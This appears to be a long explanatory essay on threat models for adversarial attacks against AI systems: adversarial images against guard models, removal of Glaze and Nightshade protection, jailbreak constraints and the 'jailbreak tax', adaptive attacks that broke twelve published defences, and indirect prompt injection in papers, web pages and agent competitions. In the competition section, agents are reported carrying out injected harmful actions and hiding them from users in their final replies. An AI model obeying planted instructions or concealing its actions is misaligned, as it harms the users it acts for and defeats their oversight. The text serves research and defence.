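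The attack succeeded on 75.6% to 85.9% of realistic requests with a max-norm limit of 16, and on 70.4% to 80.6% with a limit of 8, depending on the guard model and the set of pictures. Compressing the pictures reduced one success rate from 78.4% to 71.2%, and smoothing them reduced it to 61.4%. The attacker could also choose the kind of violation that the model reported, such as violent crime. But pictures made for one guard model fooled the others only 0.7% to 3.7% of the time, so the attacker needs to know which model a service uses and have a copy of it. A competitor might benefit from this limitation, since the pictures would not disrupt his own service.

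*The Boy Who Cried Wolf* requires imperceptibility so that users don't detect tampering and the pictures keep circulating. As evidence that people won't notice, it gives sample pictures and LPIPS distances of 0.21 and 0.31 at the two limits. LPIPS values depend on the version of the measure and on the pictures. Even so, Liu and colleagues measured average distances of no more than 0.011 for faint noise that their participants flagged about half the time, so a distance of 0.31 is weak evidence that people won't notice a change.

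The attacker probably needs only an unsuspicious picture that people want to download, so invisibility is only an assumption here. Someone who downloads a photograph of a dog has no original to compare it with, and the attacker can choose any dog. A grainy texture, a colour filter or an odd background wouldn't hurt the attack if the picture still looked worth using. The attacker could also look for natural photographs that the filter already flags by mistake. The experiment excluded these by starting only from pictures that one of the guard models had judged safe.

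An attacker may use a picture to mislead a vision-language model into describing the wrong thing. If a person looks at the picture and then reads the model's description, the attacker needs the two to seem compatible. If an AI agent collects pictures by itself and nobody opens them, the attacker can use conspicuous noise or written instructions.

### Product photographs

A seller might alter a product photograph so that a recommendation system ranks the product higher or a shopping agent chooses it. The photograph would still have to show the real product, because customers would see it and return purchases that didn't match. But they wouldn't know what the original photograph looked like. Sellers routinely brighten, crop and retouch photographs, so a customer who noticed an edit might not mind.

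The seller also has a cheaper method. He can take several ordinary photographs and use the one that the system ranks highest. Suppose a rival has submitted one photograph, and the system's scores for all the photographs come from the same distribution. If the seller chooses the best of n, the chance that it beats the rival's is

n / (n + 1).

One photograph gives the seller a 50% chance and ten give him about 91%. He needs some way to see the rankings, but no knowledge of machine learning and no hidden pattern. A calculated change might help if the system ranked photographs consistently and he had a similar model to practise on. It would be more useful against a marketplace that banned manipulation and had staff inspect photographs. The staff would see only the submitted photograph, unless the seller had uploaded an earlier version. A subtle change therefore helps a seller who fears a penalty,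 but it doesn't have to be indistinguishable from the original.

### Glaze and Nightshade

Someone can train an image generator further on a few of an artist's pictures and then use it to produce new pictures in the same style. Artists can use the tools Glaze and Nightshade to alter their pictures before publishing them, in order to disrupt this training. According to the University of Cambridge (2025), Glaze makes it harder for the model to extract the features of a style, while Nightshade causes the model to associate the style with unrelated concepts. Here the artist supplies the adversarial input, and the person copying the style has to defend against it.

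This candidate meets the four conditions better than the others. The artist has the original and can compare the two versions, and buyers look closely at the picture because they are paying for its appearance. The artist loses money or reputation if buyers notice damage. A visible mark across the picture would spoil it, and the artist would lose an audience by keeping it offline.

Even so, the limit isn't absolute. Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, note that the tools reduce the quality of published art, yet people have downloaded them more than a million times. Artists evidently accept some visible loss in exchange for the promise of protection. The protection can also succeed when the person copying the style notices the change and knows the picture is protected, as long as he can't remove it.

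*Glaze* (2023) reports that artists rated its protection successful more than 87.4% of the time, even when the copier had first transformed the pictures to weaken the protection. Hönig and colleagues then tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. They trained an image generator on 18 protected pictures from each of ten artists and had it draw ten subjects in each style. Paid online workers compared each result with one from a generator trained on unprotected pictures. Workers would prefer the result from protected pictures 50% of the time if protection made no difference, and almost never if it worked perfectly.

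With Glaze, workers preferred the result from protected pictures 30% of the time even though the team had not tried to remove the protection. The best single countermeasure was noisy upscaling, in which the copier adds random noise to the protected picture, then runs it through a program that enlarges noisy pictures and cleans them up. This also removes much of the protection. With it, the median preference rate was above 40% for all three tools. The method worked about equally well for historical artists (42.2%) and for contemporary ones whose work the generator had probably seen little of (43.5%).

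Careless workers who answered at random would also push the rate towards 50% and make the protection look useless. This is a real concern, because Liu and colleagues had received almost random answers on the same online platform. But Hönig and colleagues filtered out poor answers, and the 30% figure for untreated Glaze pictures suggests that workers could tell the difference. The team also reports that the best of four countermeasures for each picture always beat the unprotected baseline, but even if all five were equally good, the best of the four would beat the baseline four times in five.

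An artist has to act first, and the copier can then choose any method. After the study, Glaze's developers released version 2.0, which the same countermeasures defeated, and then version 2.1, which targets those countermeasures. An update can protect new pictures but not copies that people have already downloaded.

Later work has made removal easier. Foerster, Behrouzi and Rieger, in *LightShed*, present a program that identified 99.98% of pictures protected by Nightshade and raised no false alarms on unprotected ones. The program learns what the alterations look like from publicly available examples. As *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) explains, it then estimates the alteration and subtracts it:

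x_clean = x − δ̂,

where x is the protected picture and δ̂ is the estimated change. Hardly anyone looking at the picture would need to see the alteration for the program to find it.

LightShed depends on the examples it was trained on, and *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports that it fails to remove Mist's protection. The same paper found that GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, could remove it without special training. Participants judged GPT-4o's results a better match for the intended subject than those of LightShed and noisy upscaling in 87% to 100% of comparisons. Artists could try a stronger alteration that survives such cleaning, but the picture would then look worse to their audience.

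## Jailbreaks by the user of a language model

A chatbot user writes the whole message and, unlike an artist who alters a picture, doesn't have to please a human audience. Developers train language models to refuse certain requests, such as for bomb-making instructions, and many also run separate programs that screen users' messages and the model's answers. A jailbreak is an input that gets the user a forbidden answer despite these safeguards.

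Under the 2018 classification, the jailbreaker is unconstrained, like the thief alone with a stolen phone. He can send a polite question, a long invented dialogue or a string of meaningless characters, and nobody has to find it natural. His message doesn't have to convey what he wants either, because he can split a request into several questions, none of which reveals his intent on its own. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov et al., 2024) defines a jailbreak more narrowly, as a malicious request that the attacker has transformed without changing its intent, which would make the attack content-constrained. But the user cares about his wording only as far as it affects the reply. The payload is in the model's output, since the reply has to contain the forbidden help in a form he can use.

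### Why pictures needed a limit and jailbreaks don't

In the picture game, the attacker wins if

f(x) ≠ y(x),

where f(x) is the model's label for picture x and y(x) is the true one. A jailbreaker wins if

f(x) ∈ H,

where f(x) is now the model's answer to message x, and H is the set of answers that the developer forbids.

The true label y(x) depends on the picture. An attacker who replaces a cat with a dog and gets the answer "dog" has achieved nothing, and the norm limit was a rough way of keeping the true label fixed. Rando and colleagues argue that jailbreaks give researchers no reason for such a limit. The forbidden answers should never appear, so H stays the same whatever the user types. The attacker also has no original input whose meaning must be preserved or from which a distance could be measured.

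The difficulty is now in deciding whether an answer belongs to H. Early studies searched the answer for certain phrases, but most researchers now ask another language model to judge it. Rando and colleagues point out that many such judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, that attackers can fool the judges too, and that people without expertise can't tell whether bomb instructions would work.

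The rule also counts trivial successes. A user who asks a model to repeat a harmful text, and supplies the text, gets an answer in H but learns nothing. The rule could instead count a jailbreak only if the answer contains forbidden help that the input lacked. That would exclude the repeated text, but success would again depend on the input, and some cases would remain unclear, such as a model that corrects mistakes in a recipe the user already had.

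The argument works best for the few things a developer would refuse to everyone. A developer would not really refuse every request to find flaws in a piece of software, because the same answer is harmful if it goes to an attacker and useful if it goes to a company's own security staff.

Leaving out the limit is realistic, because a real user has none, but it makes defense harder. Adversarial training needs a defined set of inputs to search, and without one the developer can train only on attacks that people have thought of.

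### Fixed lengths and improbable text

Researchers could compare attacks on equal terms if they fixed the length of the text that an attacker adds to a request, an option that Rando and colleagues mention. With a length of 20 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads) and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there would still be about 10⁹⁰ possible additions. The limit would also exclude methods that real users rely on, such as long role-play, translation and conversations that approach the subject gradually. A chatbot's text box may accept a whole book, so users have no reason to keep to the limit if a longer text works better.

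Boreiko and colleagues chose a limit with a practical basis. Automated searches often produce gibberish, which a provider can filter out, so they limited how improbable the text may be. They counted how often each token follows another in a collection of a trillion tokens, including web pages, books, Reddit posts and computer code. The estimated probability of token w after token v is

P(w | v) = C(v, w) / C(v),

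where C counts occurrences. They add 1 to the count of every pair, so that a pair missing from the collection still has a small probability. The perplexity of a passage of W tokens is

PPL = ( 1/P(w₂ | w₁) × 1/P(w₃ | w₂) × … × 1/P(w_W | w_{W−1}) )^(1/(W−1)),

which is an average of how surprising each token is after the one before it. Their filter checks every run of eight tokens, and so seven pairs, and blocks the message if any run reaches a perplexity of 38,276. They chose this value because it lets 99.9% of ordinary text through.

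The filter allows some strange pairs. Suppose an ordinary pair has a probability of 1 in 100 and a strange pair has a probability of 1 in a billion.

| Strange pairs among the seven | Perplexity | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | allowed |
| 1 | 1,000 | allowed |
| 2 | 10,000 | allowed |
| 3 | 100,000 | blocked |

Measuring fluency with a table of word pairs takes little compute, and anyone can see which pair caused a message to fail. A language model could measure fluency more accurately, but the measure would differ from one model to another, and an attacker could fool it as he can fool any neural network.

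Boreiko and colleagues tested published attacks on ten open models with up to 13 billion parameters. The table shows average success rates in per cent, first for the original attacks without a filter, then for versions the team adapted to get past the filter.

| How the attack works | No filter | Adapted, with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Random search for a useful addition to the request (PRS) | 89 | 82 |
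| Search guided by the model's gradients (GCG) | 28 | 24 |
| Evolving a readable prompt (AutoDAN) | 22 | 19 |
| A second language model rewrites the request (PAIR) | 13 | 13 |

The filter stopped most of the unadapted PRS and GCG attacks, so a test without adaptation would have made it look excellent. It lowered the success rate of the adapted PRS attack by only seven percentage points on average. The largest drop was on Llama2-7b, from 82% to 63%, where the adapted attack used word pairs that were more common than those in the original. On the newer Llama3.1-8b, even the original attack used fairly natural pairs, and success fell by one point.

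A filter that blocks odd text by its perplexity pushes the attacker towards natural text, but this hinders him little. The filter also misses attacks that work by persuasion, because a well-written lie is as fluent as an honest question. It can still be worth running, since its drawbacks are very small. A service that received ten million ordinary messages a day would wrongly block about 10,000 of them.

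### Limits on queries and computing power

Limits on tries matter because an attacker who keeps trying is more likely to succeed. Rando and colleagues cite work in which random alterations to a request, or very long inputs, weakened a model's safeguards. PRS, the strongest attack in the table, makes random changes and keeps those that bring the model closer to complying. Random changes can succeed even without this selection. If each version of a request had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of success, 3,000 versions would give a 95% chance of at least one success.

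Query limits would hurt some attacks far more than others. GCG needs 500 rounds of 512 queries, or 256,000 in total, to find a 20-token addition, as Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) note in *The Attacker Moves Second*. A provider would probably notice that many queries. However, an attacker can run the search on a substitute model and query the real service once. If he can download a model that is good enough for his purpose, he may not need a search, because he can retrain the model until it stops refusing.

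A threat model can limit how much computation an attack uses. Boreiko and colleagues measure this as the total number of arithmetic operations, which doesn't depend on the attacker's hardware. They rejected a more computationally intensive fluency filter, which would have forced attackers to run a large model on every attempt, because they feared that people would mistake the extra computation for real robustness. Nasr and colleagues similarly accept that a cipher can be secure because breaking it would take more computing power than anybody has, but they don't consider a defence secure if a cluster of graphics chips can break it in a day.

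Sharing a jailbreak also lowers its cost per user, as reusing one sticker design on many road signs lowers the cost per sign. A search that costs $10,000 is out of reach for most people who want one forbidden answer, but if it produces a text that 10,000 people can copy, the cost comes to a dollar each. A budget per attacker is therefore of little use for assessing a universal jailbreak, which works for many different requests. It is more useful for a narrow one that yields a single answer.

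### Whether the answer is any use

A model that stops refusing doesn't necessarily give good answers. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured how much accuracy a jailbreak costs. They couldn't do this directly with bomb instructions, because judging them takes expertise and no unrestricted version of the model was available for comparison. Instead they taught models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as school mathematics, and then jailbroke the models. They call the loss the jailbreak tax:

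tax = (accuracy of the unrestricted model − accuracy after the jailbreak) / accuracy of the unrestricted model.

The second accuracy counts only questions that the model did not refuse.

Without an instruction to refuse, Llama 3.1 70B solved 93.9% of the school problems. Under PAIR, an attack in which a second language model rewrites the request, it lost 91% of that accuracy and solved only about 8%. A jailbreak that cancelled the instruction to refuse preserved the model's accuracy, so the loss under PAIR came from the attack and not from the safeguard. Filling the prompt with examples of a compliant assistant also reduced accuracy little, though on biology questions this got past the safeguard less than 20% of the time.

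Across the eight methods, the jailbreak tax had no clear relation to the success rate. It didn't shrink in larger models or grow consistently on harder problems. Nikolić and colleagues also tested refusals that a company had built in, by rewording mathematics problems to mention bombs or drug dealing. Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, refused 92.8% of them. PAIR and a related method got answers more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26%.

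The models date from 2024, and solving a sum about bombs is a long way from designing one. An earlier study of jailbroken agents found little loss, but it tried only one method. Even so, a success rate clearly doesn't measure what a jailbreaker gains. If s is the share of requests that get past the refusal, t is the tax and b is the unrestricted model's accuracy, the share of correct answers is

s × (1 − t) × b.

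If b is 90%, an attack that always succeeds but has a tax of 91% gives a correct answer 8% of the time, while an attack that succeeds one time in five with no tax gives one 18% of the time.

The second attack is even better for a user who can ask again, because a refusal is obvious, while the user may not notice a wrong answer. A user can test code by running it, but usually can't safely check instructions for making a poison, and a person who could spot the mistakes would have less need of the model. Wrong answers are therefore mostly a problem for the unskilled users whom developers worry about.

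Nikolić and colleagues also ask, as earlier research did, whether the user could have found the same help with an internet search. If so, even an accurate answer adds little.

### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Most developers of jailbreak defences tested them on fixed lists of old attacks, or on standard automated attacks with a small budget. Nasr and colleagues thought this was a step back from image research, where people had learned to design a new attack for each defence. They attacked 12 published defences, using whichever of their methods seemed most promising for each.

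In each method, the attacker proposes texts, scores how close each comes to the goal, and uses the best to propose new ones. In one version, a language model writes the texts and the team trains it on the scores. In another, a language model repeatedly modifies the most successful texts. A third uses gradients, which the team found unreliable on text. More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in an online contest.

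Only two of the 12 defences are mainly against jailbreaks. The others are meant to stop prompt injection, in which the harmful instructions come from a third party.

| Defence | How it works | Main threat | Success of adaptive attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPO | Adds an optimised safety instruction | Jailbreaks | 96–98 |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | Jailbreaks | 100 |
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Emphasise the user's own request | Prompt injection | over 95 |
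| StruQ, MetaSecAlign | Train the model on attacks | Prompt injection | 100, 96 |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text with a separate detector | Prompt injection | over 90 |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | Prompt injection | 71 |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text disrupts a secret test task | Prompt injection | bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | Prompt injection | 76, or 95 if the attacker knows the defence |

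The rates come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the defences. Most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. MetaSecAlign, for example, had let through 2% of a fixed set of attacks.

A fluent request presented as fiction defeated Robust Prompt Optimization (RPO), and a perplexity filter would probably have let it through. Training on a fixed set of known attacks also failed, and Nasr and colleagues note that the same approach had already failed with images.

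On a selected set of scenarios, the people in the contest found a successful attack in every one, and the automated search found one in 69% of them. The comparison favored the people, since one success by any of several hundred participants counted. Still, the result is the opposite of what happens with images, where simple programs find errors much better than people do. An automated test that finds no jailbreak is therefore weaker evidence of safety than a similar test on an image classifier.

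Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and, in some tests, the detector's confidence score, because they wanted to know whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break. Their attack success rates therefore don't predict how often an ordinary user would succeed against a service that shows only its final answer. The 96% to 100% rates for RPO and Circuit Breakers also don't measure how accurate the harmful answers were. Combining several detectors did not stop the adaptive attacks, but Nasr and colleagues say detectors can still be worth having because they stop unsophisticated attackers.

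### Safeguards on deployed models in 2026

Soon after Anthropic released Fable 5, a restricted version of its Mythos 5 model, researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. In June 2026, the US Department of Commerce barred foreign nationals from using either model, and Anthropic then suspended both for everyone. According to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*, the company called the finding a potential narrow jailbreak. It added that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, and that people would probably find universal ones eventually.

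Fable 5 returned about two weeks later. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports that the jailbroken model had identified several software flaws and written code to exploit one of them. Anthropic and the government found that less capable models could spot the same flaws, and that even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 could produce the same exploit. If so, the jailbreak gave its user almost nothing he couldn't have got from other models. This is Anthropic's account, and the company had an obvious interest in making the jailbreak look minor.

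Anthropic also trained a new filter. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that it blocks the technique "in over 99% of cases". This figure comes from the kind of fixed test that Nasr and colleagues distrust, because it covers one known technique and doesn't show how the filter would do against someone who changed the technique to get past it. The filter also rejects more harmless programming requests than before, and users had already complained that the model was too restrictive. Anthropic says it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks, though nobody had found a universal one for Fable 5 when it was released.

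Companies now pay outsiders to find jailbreaks, usually within limits the companies set. Anthropic opened a programme for reporting jailbreaks of Fable 5 that could help with cyberattacks, with staff monitoring reports around the clock. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its public safety bounty, according to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026), but runs private campaigns on particular harms, such as biological weapons risks. In October 2026 the security company Gray Swan relaunched its public contest, with $300,000 in prizes for jailbreaking leading companies' models, as Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*. Such contests rely on human ingenuity, which beat the automated search in 2025. Prizes reward people for reporting jailbreaks, but they can't rule out that someone has kept one secret.

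### Filters on answers and bans on accounts

The jailbreaker's message is unconstrained, but the service around the model can still limit him. If a filter also reads the model's answers, he needs a reply that he can use and that the filter doesn't recognise. He might ask for the answer in a disguised form, but the model may then make more mistakes. In tests by Nikolić and colleagues, translating the question into another language was one of the methods that lowered accuracy.

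When Fable 5's filter blocks a request, an older model answers it and the user sees a notification. This is fair to honest programmers, who would otherwise wonder why the answer was worse. But it also lets an attacker see clearly after every attempt whether the filter blocked it, a signal that Facebook's spam system avoids giving.

Providers can make repeated jailbreak attempts harder by closing accounts. Suppose each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success and the provider bans an account after five blocked attempts. The attacker needs about 1,000 attempts on average, or about 200 accounts. Bans therefore work only as well as the checks that stop the attacker from opening new accounts. OpenAI's public bounty reflects this by covering ways to evade suspensions and bans, though it excludes jailbreaks themselves.

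A ban does little to stop a user who copies a working jailbreak, since he may need only one attempt. It can also affect honest users. If a filter wrongly flags one ordinary message in 1,000, someone who sends 20 messages a day will collect five flags in about 250 days. The provider can let old flags expire, but a patient attacker can then spread out his attempts.

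## Prompt injection by a third party

An AI agent is a language model that acts for a user, for instance by reading mail, editing files or booking a room. This requires it to read a lot of text that the user didn't write. An attacker can plant instructions in a web page, an e-mail or a shared file to try to make the model act for the attacker instead. Unlike a jailbreaker, this attacker controls only one passage of what the model reads, and the user is often the victim.

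The developer's instructions, the user's request and the outside material all reach the model as one stream of text. Let f(d, u, e, a) be what the model does, where d is the developer's instructions, u the user's request, e the rest of the material and a the attacker's passage. The attacker chooses only a. If G is the set of actions he wants, his chance of success is

E[ 1( f(d, u, e, a) ∈ G ) ],

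which is an average over the conversations in which a model might come across the passage. The designers of the stop-sign stickers had a similar problem, because one set of stickers had to work against scenery they couldn't control. Suppose a planted e-mail works half the time when the user asks for a summary of the inbox, and never when the user asks for anything else. If three requests in ten are for summaries, it works 15% of the time.

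Under the 2018 classification, this attacker's position is mixed. He can write anything in his own passage, as the jailbreaker can in his message. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the surrounding material resemble a starting input he is given, except that he often can't see them.

The two attackers also differ in what they want. A jailbreaker wants an answer that the developer forbids whatever the user types, while someone who plants an instruction may want an action that is innocent in itself. Forwarding an invoice to an accountant is right if the user asked for it and wrong if the request came only from a stranger's e-mail, so nobody can tell whether the model made a mistake without knowing what the user asked for. The developer also can't train the model to disregard the passage containing the instruction, since a good summary of an e-mail depends on what the e-mail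 says.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies prompting attacks by who the attacker is and what he can access. A direct prompting attack comes from the system's primary user, who can send it queries. A jailbreak is a direct prompting attack meant to get round restrictions on the model's output. Indirect prompt injection comes from a third party with "resource control", the ability to modify documents or web pages that the model will read. Many people call this simply "prompt injection", but NIST's use of the term also covers a user's direct attempt to override the developer's instructions.

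The NIST categories can overlap in a single attack, because a planted passage may contain a jailbreak. NIST's taxonomy treats hiding the passage as one technique among several, whereas the 2018 classification distinguishes attacks by whether the attacker has to hide it.

### Who sees the planted text

| Who might notice | What limits the attacker | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody reads the passage | It only has to work on the model | An instruction in the part of a web server's reply that browsers don't display |
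| A person reads the page or document | The passage must be invisible to that person or look ordinary | An instruction to AI reviewers inside a scientific paper |
| The user reads the agent's report | The report must not expose the attack | A mail assistant marks an urgent message as read and leaves it out of its summary |

If no human reads the passage, the attacker is close to unconstrained. He still has to write it without knowing what request the model will be given, but the text can be as strange as he likes. Malware writers who include text aimed at AI analysts are in nearly this position until a human analyst opens the file.

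If people read the page, an attacker can easily keep it looking normal to them by hiding text, as spammers do, while the model may receive several extra paragraphs. He doesn't need to calculate a perturbation, as he would for an image, because the person and the software read different versions of the same document. If the software reads only what a person can see, he has to write something that looks ordinary, which puts the attack in the non-suspicious class.

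The third limit applies to the model's reply to the user, so it falls outside the five classes, which describe inputs. The planted passage may be obviously odd, but the reply must not be. As with a voice assistant that announces what it has done, this limit matters only if the user can still prevent the harm. For example, a user who learns that a mail assistant has hidden a deadline can go back and find the message.

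### Instructions to AI reviewers in scientific papers

In July 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei Asia* reported that researchers had hidden instructions in their manuscripts, aimed at reviewers who used language models. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, found such text in 18 manuscripts on the preprint site arXiv. Some of the instructions were only demands for praise, but those in three manuscripts outlined the whole review, including which minor weaknesses to mention. The same searches of four other preprint sites found nothing.

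Eighteen is a lower bound, because Lin could find the instruction only in posted papers. An author could include it in the version submitted to a conference, which the public never sees, and remove it before posting the paper.

The authors did not know which model a reviewer would use or what the reviewer would ask it. The request mattered in Lin's own test, where hidden instructions had no effect when the user explicitly asked for critical comments. But Lin also cites a study in which planted text raised average scores from 5.34 to 7.99, and *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) reports that hidden instructions have raised ratings across several AI reviewing systems in controlled studies.

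Some authors defended the practice as a trap for reviewers who used AI against the rules. Lin replies that a real trap would not benefit the person who set it, whereas all 18 instructions favoured the author. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) makes a similar distinction. It forbids authors to inject prompts, and its 2025 organisers, as quoted by Willison (2025), compared hiding such an instruction to trying to bribe a reviewer, which is misconduct even though reviewers aren't supposed to take bribes. In February 2026, ICML added that it wouldn't penalise text meant only to detect AI use.

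The organisers of ICML 2026 then hid their own instructions in the submitted papers to subtly influence any review a language model wrote. According to ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026), they rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because 398 reviewers who had also submitted papers had broken a promise not to use language models. The organisers were the third party here, and they needed the reviewer to notice neither the instruction in the paper nor its effect on the review.

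ICML says the method is easy to get round, especially because it was public for almost the whole review period. It may have caught only people who gave the file to a model and pasted the answer, so the 398 cases are little guide to how many reviewers used AI more carefully. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences' use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* reports that NeurIPS organisers used hidden prompts too. One critic, Atito, doubts that hidden prompts will solve the larger problems with peer review. Shah, who led the effort at ICML, calls them viable and feasible.

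Organisers can also look for hidden instructions. Lin describes a test that compares the text a computer extracts from the file with the text it recognises in a picture of the page. If the two differ, the file contains something a reader can't see. The software doesn't have to judge whether the text is malicious.

An author can also influence an AI reviewer without hiding anything. In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reworded abstracts without changing the science or knowing which model would review the paper. When the original AI review had recommended rejection, the rewording succeeded more than half the time. It also raised the model's scores for soundness and significance. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* describes another study in which similar rewriting gained papers an average of 0.45 points.

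A reworded abstract is both content-preserving and non-suspicious. It contains no instruction, so strictly speaking it isn't prompt injection. Rewording is also hard to forbid, because authors are supposed to polish their abstracts.

### Mail, adverts and the open web

Email is an attractive route because anyone can send a message to a stranger, and an assistant that reads it may also have access to the rest of the inbox. Vassilev and colleagues describe attacks in which a planted message could make a model forward a user's mail to the attacker, or send copies of itself to everyone in the user's address book. Johann Rehberger demonstrated in 2024 that an injection could make Microsoft Copilot give away personal information. These demonstrations show that such attacks are possible, but not how often criminals try them. In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt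 injections*, Gavish (2026) writes that indirect prompt injection isn't the kind of problem "you 'solve' and move on", and that an attack on an assistant may not need the user to type anything.

Researchers can search the web for planted instructions, though not strangers' inboxes. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion pages from an October 2025 web archive for 3,963 telltale phrases and checked the matches by hand. They confirmed planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one in 124,000. Adding results from two search engines for internet-connected machines brought the total to 15,387 instructions on 11,722 pages.

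The table gives the apparent purposes. Some instructions had more than one.

| Purpose | Instructions |
|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system, mostly by making it produce rubbish | 8,894 |
| Stopping AI from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Revealing whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 |
| Redirecting the model, purpose unclear | 2,632 |
| Promoting a product, source or person | 1,521 |
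| Stealing data | 13 |

The sites' operators planted 78% of the instructions. Another 20% were in material that others had supplied, such as job advertisements, and 1.4% were in comments and similar contributions. Most of the people who planted instructions therefore control the site and don't need to hide from its owner, as an intruder would. Many of them are trying to keep AI programs away.

More than 87% of the instructions were invisible to people visiting the sites. About 70% were in places that browsers never display, while others were on the page but too small, too faint or covered by something else. Of the rest, only 236 were visible, and most of the others had disappeared by the time the team checked. Hiding an instruction doesn't prove an intention to deceive, since a site owner who wants to address only machines has good reason not to show it to people.

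Data theft may be more common than the 13 cases suggest. The search relied on known phrases, so it would miss disguised or non-English instructions. It also couldn't cover pages behind a login, or sites that show the instruction only to AI visitors. An attacker who wants a particular company's data would probably e-mail the instruction instead of putting it on a website.

Google searched the same archive and published similar findings in April 2026. It mostly found pranks, attempts to improve a business's standing in AI answers, and efforts to deter AI visitors. The few attempts at theft or destruction were crude and looked like individuals' experiments. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no total, so the starting number could be very small. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported its first case of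 a page with hidden instructions meant to get an advert past an AI reviewer. The page has to look normal to customers while the reviewing model follows the hidden instructions.

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether models follow the planted text. They had 13 models summarise pages planted with one of 100 different instructions, with each page in four formats. The models followed the instruction in 81 of the 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was 3.9% when the researchers stripped the page to plain text, and 8% for the smallest models in that format. It was 1.1% when they kept the page's structure, which gives the model clues that a passage is hidden.

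Part of that difference is misleading, since a model that can't process a long page can't follow instructions in it. With the full page code, 20.3% of runs ended in an error. But a shorter format that kept the structure had the same 1.1% rate and errors in only 3.5% of runs, so structure probably helps. In six runs, the model warned about the instruction and then followed it.

### A competition that required concealment

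Site owners write the same text for every visiting model. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied people who could tailor the text to one conversation. In a public competition, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models from 2025, across 41 scenarios in which agents called software tools, wrote code or operated a computer screen.

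Each participant controlled a fixed slot in one source, such as the body of an e-mail. They could read the whole conversation up to that point, knew which harmful action they had to cause and saw which tools the agent had used. The agent then had one turn. In 34 of the 41 scenarios, the participant succeeded if the agent carried out the action and its final reply passed a test scored by another language model, which always included concealment among its criteria. The other seven scenarios checked only the action.

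Dziemian and colleagues chose this rule because users tend to read only the final reply. The agent's log of actions is usually available but too long for most people to check. Dziemian and colleagues compare their competition with eight earlier benchmarks for agents, including AgentDojo, InjecAgent and WASP. Six of the eight tested instructions planted by third parties, and none required the attack to stay concealed.

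Participants succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, and in 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the least resistant. Concealment greatly affects these figures. The table separates the two requirements for four models. The first column is approximate, and for the Claude models it is the last column divided by the middle one.

| Model | Agent carried out the harmful action (% of attempts) | Reply also passed (% of those) | Both (% of attempts) |
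|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16 | 53 | 8.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.1 | 41.9 | 1.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.7 | 37.1 | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.1 | 23.7 | 0.5 |

Haiku was 2.6 times as vulnerable as Opus by the last column, but only about 1.5 times as vulnerable by the first. Much of the gap between the two models comes from what each told the user afterwards. The last column is the better guide for actions the user can undo. The first is better for actions they can't, such as sending a password to a stranger, and for Opus it is about four times as high as the last.

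### What a success rate counts

The competition's rates are shares of all attempts, including first drafts by beginners. A real attacker would send only a text that had already worked. When the team reran successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models they had beaten, at least half worked again. The rerun included 44 attacks that had beaten Opus, and these worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. Participants found at least one successful attack on Opus in 13 of 37 scenarios. Opus therefore failed in 0.5% of attempts, 35% of scenarios or at least half of the reruns, depending on what is counted.

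Attackers in the competition could see the conversation and knew which tools the agent had, which raised their success rates. Attackers elsewhere seldom have this information, so Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on vulnerability to a single-turn attack. They had also asked companies to switch off the filters that normally run alongside the models. But an attacker may not need to know much about the conversation. One family of 63 nearly identical texts worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models, with only small changes for each case.

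The competition's results are also not an upper bound on what an attacker could do. The competition allowed no multi-turn attacks, and Nasr and colleagues got far higher success rates against most published defences by refining their attacks against each one.

| Test | What the attacker controls | What the attacker knows | Concealment required | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dziemian and colleagues | A slot in one e-mail, file or page | The conversation and the target action | Yes, in 34 of 41 scenarios | 0.5–8.5% of attempts |
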